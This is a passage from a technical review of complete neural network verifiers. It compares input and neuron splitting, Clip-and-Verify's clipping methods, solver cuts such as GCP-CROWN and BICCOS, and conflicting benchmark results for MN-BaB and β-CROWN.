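Splitting a neuron eliminates that neuron's error, while splitting an input reduces the errors of many neurons but may not eliminate any. For example, on the box where x1 lies between 1 − δ and 1, the bound on y1 + y2 is too high by 2δ/(2 + δ), which approaches zero as δ shrinks but stays positive. Input splitting can therefore prove any property whose true minimum is above zero, but it may need very small boxes when many errors add up.

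In the 20-input network with 10 separate copies of the example, the copies' errors must total less than 0.5 near the corner where every x1 equals 1. A search that splits only the x1 ranges needs 54 splits to reach a small enough box there, whereas neuron splitting needs 20 splits on the corresponding branch.

### How Clip-and-Verify reuses linear bounds

Bound propagation already produces a linear bound on f. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues turn this bound into a constraint that limits the search to inputs where the bound is zero or negative. The verifier can use this constraint in two ways.

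Relaxed clipping uses a linear constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 to shrink the input box. To find the largest possible value of an input x_i with a positive coefficient a_i, the method sets every other input to the end of its range that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for x_i. If the result is below the old upper limit, it becomes the new one. A negative coefficient gives a new lower limit in the same way. For a single constraint, this produces the smallest box that contains every input point still in doubt, and the computation grows linearly with the number of inputs. With several constraints, the method applies each to the original box in parallel and keeps the tightest limits. The verifier then minimises its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the new box, without propagating them again.

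Complete clipping keeps the constraint and uses it to tighten the range of one neuron at a time. To raise a neuron's lower limit, it adds the constraint to the neuron's linear lower bound with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and minimises over the box. The result is concave and piecewise linear in λ, so its maximum over λ ≥ 0 is at λ = 0 or at a breakpoint. The method finds this maximum without gradient ascent by sorting the breakpoints and locating where the slope changes from positive to negative.

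In the two-neuron example, the root bound f ≥ 0.5 − x1 gives the constraint 0.5 − x1 ≤ 0. The lower limit of h1 = x1 + x2 is then

0.5λ − |1 − λ| − 1.

This is −2 at λ = 0 and reaches its maximum of −0.5 at the kink λ = 1. Relaxed clipping gives the same limit here because the constraint involves only one input.

With several constraints, optimising one multiplier at a time may miss the best combination, but the bound is still sound. Zhou and colleagues also tried PDLP, Google's solver for large linear programs. When they stopped it after ten iterations, it failed to return a usable bound in 48% of calls.

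A neuron split can supply constraints too. At the root, the verifier stores linear upper and lower bounds on every unstable neuron in terms of the input. If the search then assumes h ≥ 0, the stored upper bound on h must be at least 0, and if it assumes h ≤ 0, the stored lower bound must be at most 0. These constraints accumulate along a branch of the tree.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a network in which x1 ranges over [−1, 2] and x2 over [−2, 1], with

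h1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6 and h2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7.

Before the split, h2 can be as high as 5, so the second neuron is unstable. After a split on h1 ≤ 0, relaxed clipping shrinks the box to x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 5/7, where h2 is at most −2.71. Complete clipping gives the exact maximum, −3. Both methods stabilize the second neuron without splitting it. MN-BaB would not, because after a split it recomputes ranges only in later layers.

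Relaxed clipping loses much of its effect when there are many inputs. Suppose n inputs each range over [−1, 1], and the constraint requires their sum to be at least s. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box only if s is above n − 2. With two inputs, any positive s is enough, but with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, s must exceed 3,070, and the largest possible sum is 3,072. For a neuron that computes the sum, complete clipping raises the lower bound to s for any n.

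### Results with input splits

When it splits inputs, *Clip-and-Verify* repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of boxes, each with the linear bound on f from the previous round.
2. Use these bounds to tighten the ranges of selected neurons by complete clipping, and compute a new bound on f.
3. Split every box that remains unproved, and pass the new linear bound to both halves.
4. Shrink each half by relaxed clipping, and discard it if no input satisfies the constraint.

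Clipping after the split removes more than clipping before it. If x1 and x2 both range over [0, 1], clipping with the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 1 removes nothing from the box. If the verifier first splits x2 at 0.5, x1 must be at least 0.5 in the lower part, so clipping removes half of that part.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three competition benchmarks: lsnc (stability of neural controllers), acasxu (the aircraft networks), and nn4sys (networks for computer systems). The table gives the number of subproblems, in millions, and the total time on the properties proved.

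| Method | lsnc | acasxu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3; 115 s | 7.15; 281 s | 4.44; 1,581 s |
| Relaxed | 92.4; 99 s | 3.12; 151 s | 2.69; 1,194 s |
| Relaxed, after the split | 66.4; 98 s | 2.56; 150 s | 2.30; 1,166 s |
| Complete | 5.3; 84 s | 1.53; 169 s | 2.14; 2,846 s |

All versions proved the same number of properties, except that clipping proved one more on acasxu.

Complete clipping always gives the smallest tree, but it is the fastest method only on lsnc. There, it reduces the number of subproblems by a factor of 12 compared with relaxed clipping after the split, but each takes about 11 times as long, so it is only slightly faster overall. On nn4sys, it removes only 7% of the remaining subproblems and more than doubles the time.

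The times without clipping are less reliable. Zhou and colleagues' per-instance acasxu times add up to about 160 seconds without clipping, not 281, probably because the larger total comes from a different run. In the per-instance results, clipping saved at most about a tenth of the time on the properties that every version proved. Most of these properties took about a second with or without clipping, even though clipping halved the number of subproblems.

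The benefit on acasxu came from two hard properties. One took 19.2 seconds without clipping, 2.6 with relaxed clipping after the split and 3.6 with complete clipping. The other timed out without clipping, but every version with clipping proved it in under 10 seconds.

Complete clipping helped most on a harder set of control problems with a three-day limit. For a drone model with six state variables, the search without clipping timed out. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours after 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in about 22 hours after 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished, in about 29 hours. A problem with six inputs can therefore still require a huge search, and tighter ranges can allow that search to reach a proof within the time limit.

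### Results with neuron splits

When the search splits neurons, complete clipping has many more ranges to tighten, and Zhou and colleagues apply it only to selected neurons. They rank the neurons in each layer by one part of the BaBSR score, which is the triangle's largest gap multiplied by the size of the neuron's negative coefficient in the bound. The table shows how the number of selected neurons affects the average number of subproblems and the average time.

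| Neurons tightened per layer | CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,109; 4.2 s | – | – |
| 10 | – | 726; 26.1 s | 388; 16.2 s |
| 20 | 4,462; 4.2 s | 640; 24.3 s | 342; 15.1 s |
| 50 | 4,373; 4.8 s | – | – |
| All | 1,882; 8.2 s | 521; 36.5 s | 278; 22.7 s |

Tightening every neuron gives the smallest tree but takes the longest on all three benchmarks. On CNN-A-Mix, tightening 20 or 50 neurons proved 86 properties, compared with 84 when none were tightened and 85 when all were. Zhou and colleagues write that selecting neurons reduced the time on this network by up to 19%, but their figures show no reduction. The average times cover only proved properties, so the two additional proofs may have raised them.

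The choice of neurons also affects verification time. With 20 neurons per layer, verification with randomly chosen neurons took 29.1 seconds on CIFAR-100 and 18.1 seconds on TinyImageNet, about a fifth longer than with neurons chosen by score.

Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet, out of 200 each. On CIFAR-100, the average number of subproblems fell from 1,536 to 153, but the average time fell only from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds. On TinyImageNet, the average number of subproblems fell from 831 to 188, while the average time rose from 8.7 to 9.5 seconds.

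The same experiment on lsnc, with input splits, gave the opposite result to the image benchmarks. The total time fell each time complete clipping tightened another sixth of the neurons, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 with all. One likely reason is that tightening a neuron's range requires sorting one kink per input, and lsnc has few inputs while a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072. The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, though, because complete clipping was also slow on nn4sys, where verifiers split inputs too.

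### Would multi-neuron constraints help with input splits?

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of multi-neuron constraints in a search that splits inputs. Zhang and colleagues left acasxu and nn4sys out of their GCP-CROWN tests because those benchmarks have few inputs and need input splits. MN-BaB's 2022 competition version could split the input box, but its results don't isolate the constraints' effect either.

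Reusing constraints from the root would be as sound with input splits as with neuron splits, but it is less clear how useful they would remain. In the two-neuron example, the joint constraint improves the bound by 1 at the root, by 0.67 on the half where x1 is positive, and by 0.4 where x1 is between 0.5 and 1. The constraint still gives the exact maximum on each of these boxes, but it improves the bound less because the triangle relaxations are tighter there. Once both inputs lie in [−0.5, 0.5], the old constraint is redundant, just as it is when neuron splits in an earlier layer narrow them that far.

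Computing new constraints for every box would probably take too long. On lsnc, the search with relaxed clipping after the split handled a box every 1.5 microseconds on average, thanks to large GPU batches. If new constraints added a millisecond per box, they would have to reduce the number of boxes by a factor of more than 600 to save time. Constraints computed once at the root avoid this work, but they still slow every bound computation and are likely to be weakest in the smallest boxes, which make up most of a deep tree.

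The cuts that BICCOS infers from proved subproblems can't be used directly with input splits, because an input split doesn't fix any ReLU indicators. A verifier that splits inputs can instead discard the proved part of the input box, as relaxed clipping does.

The clipping results are some evidence that tighter relaxations can help with input splits, since complete clipping was the fastest method on lsnc and the only one to solve the largest drone problem. Clipping narrows the ranges but still relaxes each neuron with its own triangle, so these results don't show what joint constraints would add. With neuron splits, clipping and joint constraints seem to complement each other. β-CROWN proved 20 of the 30 oval22 properties on its own, 22 with clipping, 25 with solver cuts and 27 with both. The cuts might help less with input splits, which already remove some of the error that the cuts would.

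## What comparisons on the same problems show

Several research groups have run their verifiers on the same networks, images and perturbation sizes. In these tests, cutting planes helped more on small image classifiers than on large ones. Results conflict for MN-BaB's multi-neuron constraints, and some reported gains shrank when other researchers repeated the tests.

### Branches and seconds on oval20

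Zhang and colleagues list results for thirteen methods on oval20, the benchmark on which GCP-CROWN settled every property within the one-hour limit. The table shows seven of them on the Base network. The last column is the average number of branches divided by the average time.

| Method | Time | Branches | Time-outs | Branches per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver, BaBSR | 2,367.8 s | 1,021 | 36% | 0.4 |
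| Lagrangian decomposition, BaBSR | 807.9 s | 195,480 | 20% | 242 |
| Lagrangian decomposition, FSB | 309.3 s | 38,239 | 7% | 124 |
| Active sets, BaBSR | 381.8 s | 12,005 | 7% | 31 |
| Mixed-integer solver | 335.5 s | 8,523 | 3% | 25 |
| β-CROWN | 118.2 s | 208,018 | 3% | 1,760 |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s | 2,581 | 0% | 634 |

Lagrangian decomposition is another way to bound the triangle relaxation on a GPU. The mixed-integer solver is Gurobi, which works on the exact encoding, adds its own cuts and starts from neuron ranges tightened by bound propagation.

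Active sets and GCP-CROWN both need far fewer branches than β-CROWN, but only GCP-CROWN is faster. Active sets need 17 times fewer branches but take 56 times as long on each, so they take about three times as long overall. GCP-CROWN needs 81 times fewer branches and takes less than three times as long on each, so it is 29 times faster.

GCP-CROWN probably computes bounds faster than 634 per second, because that rate includes start-up time. It took 3.9 seconds for only 111 branches on the Deep network, so start-up probably also accounts for most of its 4.1 seconds on Base. Start-up hardly affects β-CROWN's rate, which comes mainly from hour-long runs.

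Start-up time also helps explain why GCP-CROWN finished sooner than β-CROWN on Deep, in 3.9 seconds against 5.7, even though it needed 111 branches and β-CROWN needed 41. At its rate on Base, β-CROWN would get through 41 branches in about 0.02 seconds. Even if each bound takes much longer on Deep, branching accounts for little of either time, so the difference is almost no evidence about the effect of cuts.

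The averages also depend on the time limit, because each time-out counts as the full 3,600 seconds. If the limit were two hours and the three Base properties on which β-CROWN timed out remained undecided, its average would rise from 118 to 226 seconds, and GCP-CROWN would appear 56 times faster instead of 29. The number of branches also depends on the limit, since a verifier keeps splitting an undecided property until time runs out. If β-CROWN branched at a steady rate, about nine tenths of its branches came from the three time-outs.

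The times also come from different machines, because Zhang and colleagues took many of the older results from the literature. A faster GPU could explain part of GCP-CROWN's advantage in running time, but it would not by itself reduce the number of branches needed for a proof.

The verifiers also use different branching rules. With Lagrangian decomposition, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the number of branches on Base by a factor of five and the time by a factor of 2.6. Lagrangian decomposition with FSB was faster than active sets with BaBSR on Base, about as fast on Wide, and much faster on Deep, where it took 10.5 seconds against 190.3. On this benchmark, a better branching rule therefore helped at least as much as the tighter relaxation of one ReLU and all its inputs. Because β-CROWN uses FSB, comparing active sets with it understates how well the tighter relaxation could perform with an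 equally good rule.

### When a solver beats a fast search

The mixed-integer solver is slow on oval20, but it left no more properties undecided than β-CROWN did. Each timed out on three Base properties. On Wide, the solver decided all 100 properties, at an average of 204 seconds, while β-CROWN timed out on two.

The solver's advantage was larger on oval21, which has 30 harder properties from the same family of networks and a limit of 720 seconds. It proved 15 of them. The three best tools in the 2021 competition, including α,β-CROWN, had each proved 11. GCP-CROWN proved 23, out of at most 27 that any verifier could prove. (The text of the paper says 22, but the reported share of time-outs fits 23.)

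On cifar10-resnet, a benchmark of residual networks, α,β-CROWN did better than the solver, reversing their order on the other benchmark. The solver proved 46 of 72 properties, α,β-CROWN had proved 58 in the competition, and GCP-CROWN proved 63. These networks have more layers than Base and Wide, and the time limit was only 300 seconds, so either difference could have reduced the number of properties the solver proved. GCP-CROWN, which combines a solver's cuts with a fast search, led on both benchmarks.

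### Conflicting results for MN-BaB

MN-BaB's developers found that it proved more images robust than β-CROWN on two of three residual networks. Zhang and colleagues later ran MN-BaB and found that it did worse than β-CROWN on most of the networks they tried.

The test used seven networks from earlier work on SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite relaxation. SDP-FO took more than 20 hours per image and proved fewer images robust than β-CROWN on all seven networks. MN-BaB ran on four of them. The table gives verified accuracy on 200 images per network and the average time per image. The last column gives the upper limit on verified accuracy, found by adversarial attacks.

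| CIFAR-10 network | PRIMA | MN-BaB | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 41.5%; 4.8 s | 42.5%; 68.3 s | 44.0%; 5.8 s | 48.5%; 9.8 s | 50.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0%; 4.9 s | 46.0%; 37.7 s | 46.0%; 5.6 s | 48.5%; 5.7 s | 49.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 37.5%; 34.3 s | 35.0%; 140.3 s | 41.5%; 49.6 s | 47.5%; 29.2 s | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5%; 7.0 s | 49.0%; 70.9 s | 50.5%; 5.9 s | 55.5%; 12.4 s | 57.5% |

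MN-BaB ties with β-CROWN on CNN-A-Adv-4 and proves three fewer images on CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Mix-4. On CNN-A-Mix it proves 13 fewer.

Network size explains some of the conflict. All four networks have the same layers as the oval Wide network and 6,244 ReLUs each, while ResNet6-A has 10,340. MN-BaB's developers claimed an advantage mainly on larger networks, and in their own tests it was no better than β-CROWN on the small ConvSmall networks. But size cannot explain why MN-BaB does so much worse on CNN-A-Mix than on CNN-A-Adv, which are the same size. The larger CNN-B networks in the same collection would have been a better test of the developers' claim, but Zhang and colleagues could not run MN-BaB on them because it did not support the network structure or failed with another error.

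CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Mix probably differ in how they were trained. CNN-A-Mix is harder to verify, with β-CROWN leaving 11.5% of the images undecided, compared with 6% on CNN-A-Adv. Extra tightness was useful on CNN-A-Mix, where GCP-CROWN gained 6 points over β-CROWN, compared with 4.5 points on CNN-A-Adv. If tighter relaxations help most on networks that are hard to verify, MN-BaB should also have done relatively well on CNN-A-Mix, but it did not benefit from the extra tightness.

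MN-BaB's time limit was no shorter than its rivals'. It had 600 seconds per image, while GCP-CROWN had 200. The longer limit makes MN-BaB look slower. On CNN-A-Mix, it left 18% of the images undecided, and if each of these ran for the full 600 seconds, they account for 108 of the 140 seconds it averaged per image.

The PRIMA results suggest that MN-BaB's implementation or settings were at fault. On CNN-A-Mix, PRIMA proved five more images than MN-BaB, even though MN-BaB takes its constraints from PRIMA and then adds splitting. With equally good bounds at the root, splitting can only add proofs. MN-BaB probably started from weaker bounds in this test, perhaps because it used fewer constraints or did not find good multipliers for them. PRIMA's own tool may also have used different settings. MN-BaB's small batches also put it at a disadvantage to β-CROWN, whose code bounds 4,096 subproblems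 at a time on these networks.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome, and each tool did better when its own developers ran it. A complete verifier has many settings, and a rival is less likely to know which ones matter. The two versions of the oval21 benchmark allow a partial check of how much it mattered who ran MN-BaB. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the 2021 version, where it proved 10 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN had proved in the competition. The 2022 competition used a new sample of 30 properties, and MN-BaB proved 19 of them when its own developers configured it. Zhou and colleagues later ran β-CROWN without cuts on the 2022 sample, and it proved 20. The hardware differed, but MN-BaB proved one fewer property than a triangle-based search whether its rivals or its developers ran it.

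Given these results, rivals' mistakes alone are unlikely to explain why MN-BaB does not lead on small networks. The results are weaker evidence about the residual networks on which its developers found the largest gains, because nobody else in these comparisons tested those. Later tables by Zhou and colleagues reuse the MN-BaB figures from Zhang and colleagues' test, so they are not an independent replication.

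### Repeating the tests on one machine

In their SDP-FO comparison, Zhang and colleagues compared new GCP-CROWN results with β-CROWN results from 2021. For BICCOS, Zhou and colleagues reran both methods on one server with the same time limits and branching rule. β-CROWN's results improved by 0.5 to 2 points on all seven networks, while GCP-CROWN's stayed about the same, so the average gain from solver cuts fell from 3.8 points to 2.4. In a third set of runs, for *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues measured a gain of 3.0 points. Cuts do help, but between a fifth and two fifths of the original 3.8-point gain seems to have come from an outdated baseline.

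The gain on oval was also smaller in the later comparison. GCP-CROWN proved 23 properties in the 2021 sample, about twice the 11 proved by the best competition tools. In the 2022 sample, with both methods run on the same machine, solver cuts increased the number of proofs by a quarter, from 20 to 25. The samples contain different properties, so they can't show how much of the difference in gain came from the improved baseline.

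The runs on one machine also show most clearly how the gains change with scale. The second column of the next table gives the number of properties that β-CROWN did not prove and no attack disproved. The other columns show how many more properties each method proved than β-CROWN. BICCOS here means the automatic version, which can combine its inferred cuts with solver cuts.

| Benchmark | Left open by β-CROWN | Gain from solver cuts | Gain from BICCOS |
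|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 11 | −1 | 9 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 21 | 10 | 12 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 35 | 3 | 14 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| oval21, 2022 sample | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 49 | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 22 | −1 | 5 |

Solver cuts help less on larger networks. They settle 26 of the 49 open properties on the four small CIFAR networks (CNN-A), which have roughly 0.2 million parameters each, and 8 of 50 on the two CNN-B networks, which have about 2 million. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which have 14 million or more, the solver produces no cuts, so there is no gain. The gain from BICCOS falls more slowly across these three groups, from 33 of 49 to 26 of 50 and then 11 of 71. In total, β-CROWN proves 20 properties on the oval sample,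 solver cuts prove 25 and BICCOS proves 26. On CIFAR-100, the totals are 119, 119 and 125.

Some of the open properties may be false even though no attack has disproved them, so it may be impossible to prove them all. Zhou and colleagues give the limit for the oval sample as 29 properties, the figure used here, in their comparison with other tools, but as 27 in their ablation.

BICCOS did less well in the *Clip-and-Verify* runs. Its gain over β-CROWN fell from 26 images to 17 on the two CNN-B networks together, and from 11 properties to 5 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. β-CROWN's own counts on the two large benchmarks did not change. The settings may have differed, since the automatic version of BICCOS can switch its components on and off. A lead of three or four properties out of 200 is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, because it is no larger than the variation between two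 runs by overlapping research teams.

In the same runs, adding clipping to β-CROWN proved 2 more images on the four small CIFAR networks, while adding solver cuts proved 29 more. Across CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, clipping proved 12 more properties and BICCOS cuts proved 5 more. With both, the verifier proved 131 properties on CIFAR-100 and 144 on TinyImageNet, 21 more in total than with neither. This exceeds the 17 expected from adding the separate gains, but a difference of a few properties would reverse that result.

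A network that is too large for one way of tightening the relaxation can therefore still benefit from another. Clipping, for example, needs no solver, and large networks have many loose neuron ranges that it can tighten.

### What competition results can show

VNN-COMP seems to offer a more neutral comparison, since each team prepares its own tool. α,β-CROWN won in 2021, before it had general cuts, and again in 2022, when it included GCP-CROWN. The version that won in 2024 included BICCOS, and the 2025 winner included clipping as well. Since the tool had already won without the tighter relaxations, its later victories cannot be credited to them alone.

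The 2022 competition is the most relevant here because the winner, α,β-CROWN, used solver cuts and the runner-up, MN-BaB, used multi-neuron constraints. On oval21, α,β-CROWN proved 25 properties and MN-BaB proved 19. On a benchmark that combined CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, MN-BaB proved 60. Zhou and colleagues later ran the same benchmark and proved 70 properties with β-CROWN, 69 with solver cuts and 72 with BICCOS, out of at most 95. So even on large networks, β-CROWN's triangle-based search proved more properties than MN-BaB did, though it ran on different hardware and had two more years of development.

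Differences between whole tools can be much larger than the effect of any one relaxation. In the 2024 competition, another verifier, PyRAT, proved 67 properties on CIFAR-100 and 48 on TinyImageNet. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, β-CROWN without any cuts proved 119 and 135, and switching to BICCOS added only 6 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on TinyImageNet. Attributing the whole difference between PyRAT and BICCOS to cutting planes would therefore overestimate their effect by a factor of about ten or more.

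A total score also covers many problems on which cuts hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues considered only two of the eight scoring benchmarks of 2021, oval21 and cifar10-resnet, suitable for testing GCP-CROWN. They left out the other six for three reasons:

- Two benchmarks, acasxu and nn4sys, have few inputs and need input splits.
- Three consist of small fully connected networks that a mixed-integer solver can handle directly.
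- One contains mostly false properties, so it mainly tests how well a tool finds counterexamples.

A tool could gain many points from a better attack or a faster start-up without improving its relaxation. Teams can also use different methods on different benchmarks, as MN-BaB's developers did in 2022 when they chose its mode by hand. The total score then depends partly on how well a team matched methods to benchmarks.

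An experiment that tests one component has to keep the rest of the verifier fixed. Zhou and colleagues tried to do this for BICCOS by comparing it with Venus2, a verifier that adds constraints on which neurons can be active together and passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. They exported BICCOS's cuts to the same kind of solver, so that any advantage could not come from GPU bound propagation. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks, although Venus2 also splits the problem into several stronger ones before solving them.

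This is better evidence for the quality of the cuts than a competition score. However, finding the cuts required running BICCOS first, and it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the times include that run. If they do not, the experiment shows that the cuts are strong but leaves out S, the set-up work in the break-even condition.

### Conditions that go with a gain

Five conditions recur in explanations of when tighter relaxations help, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others: a long time limit, difficult properties, network size, weak regularisation and many unstable neurons.

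The effect of the **time limit** is the easiest to test, because a run with a long limit also shows what the verifier would have proved under any shorter one, provided its settings don't depend on the limit. In Zhou and colleagues' plots of properties solved against time, BICCOS starts slightly behind β-CROWN but later overtakes it. They consider the delay negligible on properties that take only a few seconds to verify. Slower forms of tightening need much more time. In Shmuel and Katz's experiments, joint constraints for nearly all neurons did best on one network, but only because the limit was almost four hours.

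Properties of the same network differ in how much they gain, which is direct evidence that **difficulty** matters too. On oval20, solver cuts saved a few seconds on most properties and settled five on which β-CROWN timed out. But researchers usually call a property difficult because the looser method took a long time on it, and this favours the tighter method. If two equally good verifiers each time out on a few properties partly by chance, each will look better on the properties where the other timed out. A fairer comparison would sort the properties by something measured before the search, such as the triangle bound at the root. The published tables do not do this, so the observed effect is probably overstated.

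**Network size** limits solver cuts because the solver is too slow to produce any for the largest networks. The other evidence on size is only correlational, since the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks also differ from the CNN-A networks in architecture, training data and number of classes. The direction of the correlation also varies by method. As networks grew, solver cuts helped less and clipping helped more. MN-BaB's developers reported larger gains on some larger networks, but others have not confirmed those gains.

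**Regularisation** comes closest to a controlled test, because two pairs of networks have the same architecture and different training. In both pairs, the tighter relaxation settled more images on the network that was harder to verify, where more were still open, but a smaller share of them. With BaBSR, MN-BaB's constraints settled 5 of 33 open images on the weakly regularised ResNet6-A and 2 of 10 on ResNet6-B. Solver cuts settled 10 of 21 on CNN-A-Mix and 6 of 9 on CNN-A-Adv. With so few images, neither difference in share is conclusive.

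The number of **unstable neurons** has the clearest theoretical argument of any condition but the least direct evidence. In the network made of separate copies, small errors in many neurons can force an exponential number of splits. However, none of the benchmark tables in these comparisons reports how many neurons were unstable for each property, and none of the experiments varied that number while keeping the network fixed. Larger networks, weaker regularisation and larger perturbations all tend to produce more unstable neurons, so the number could be a common cause of several of the other patterns or merely rise along with them.
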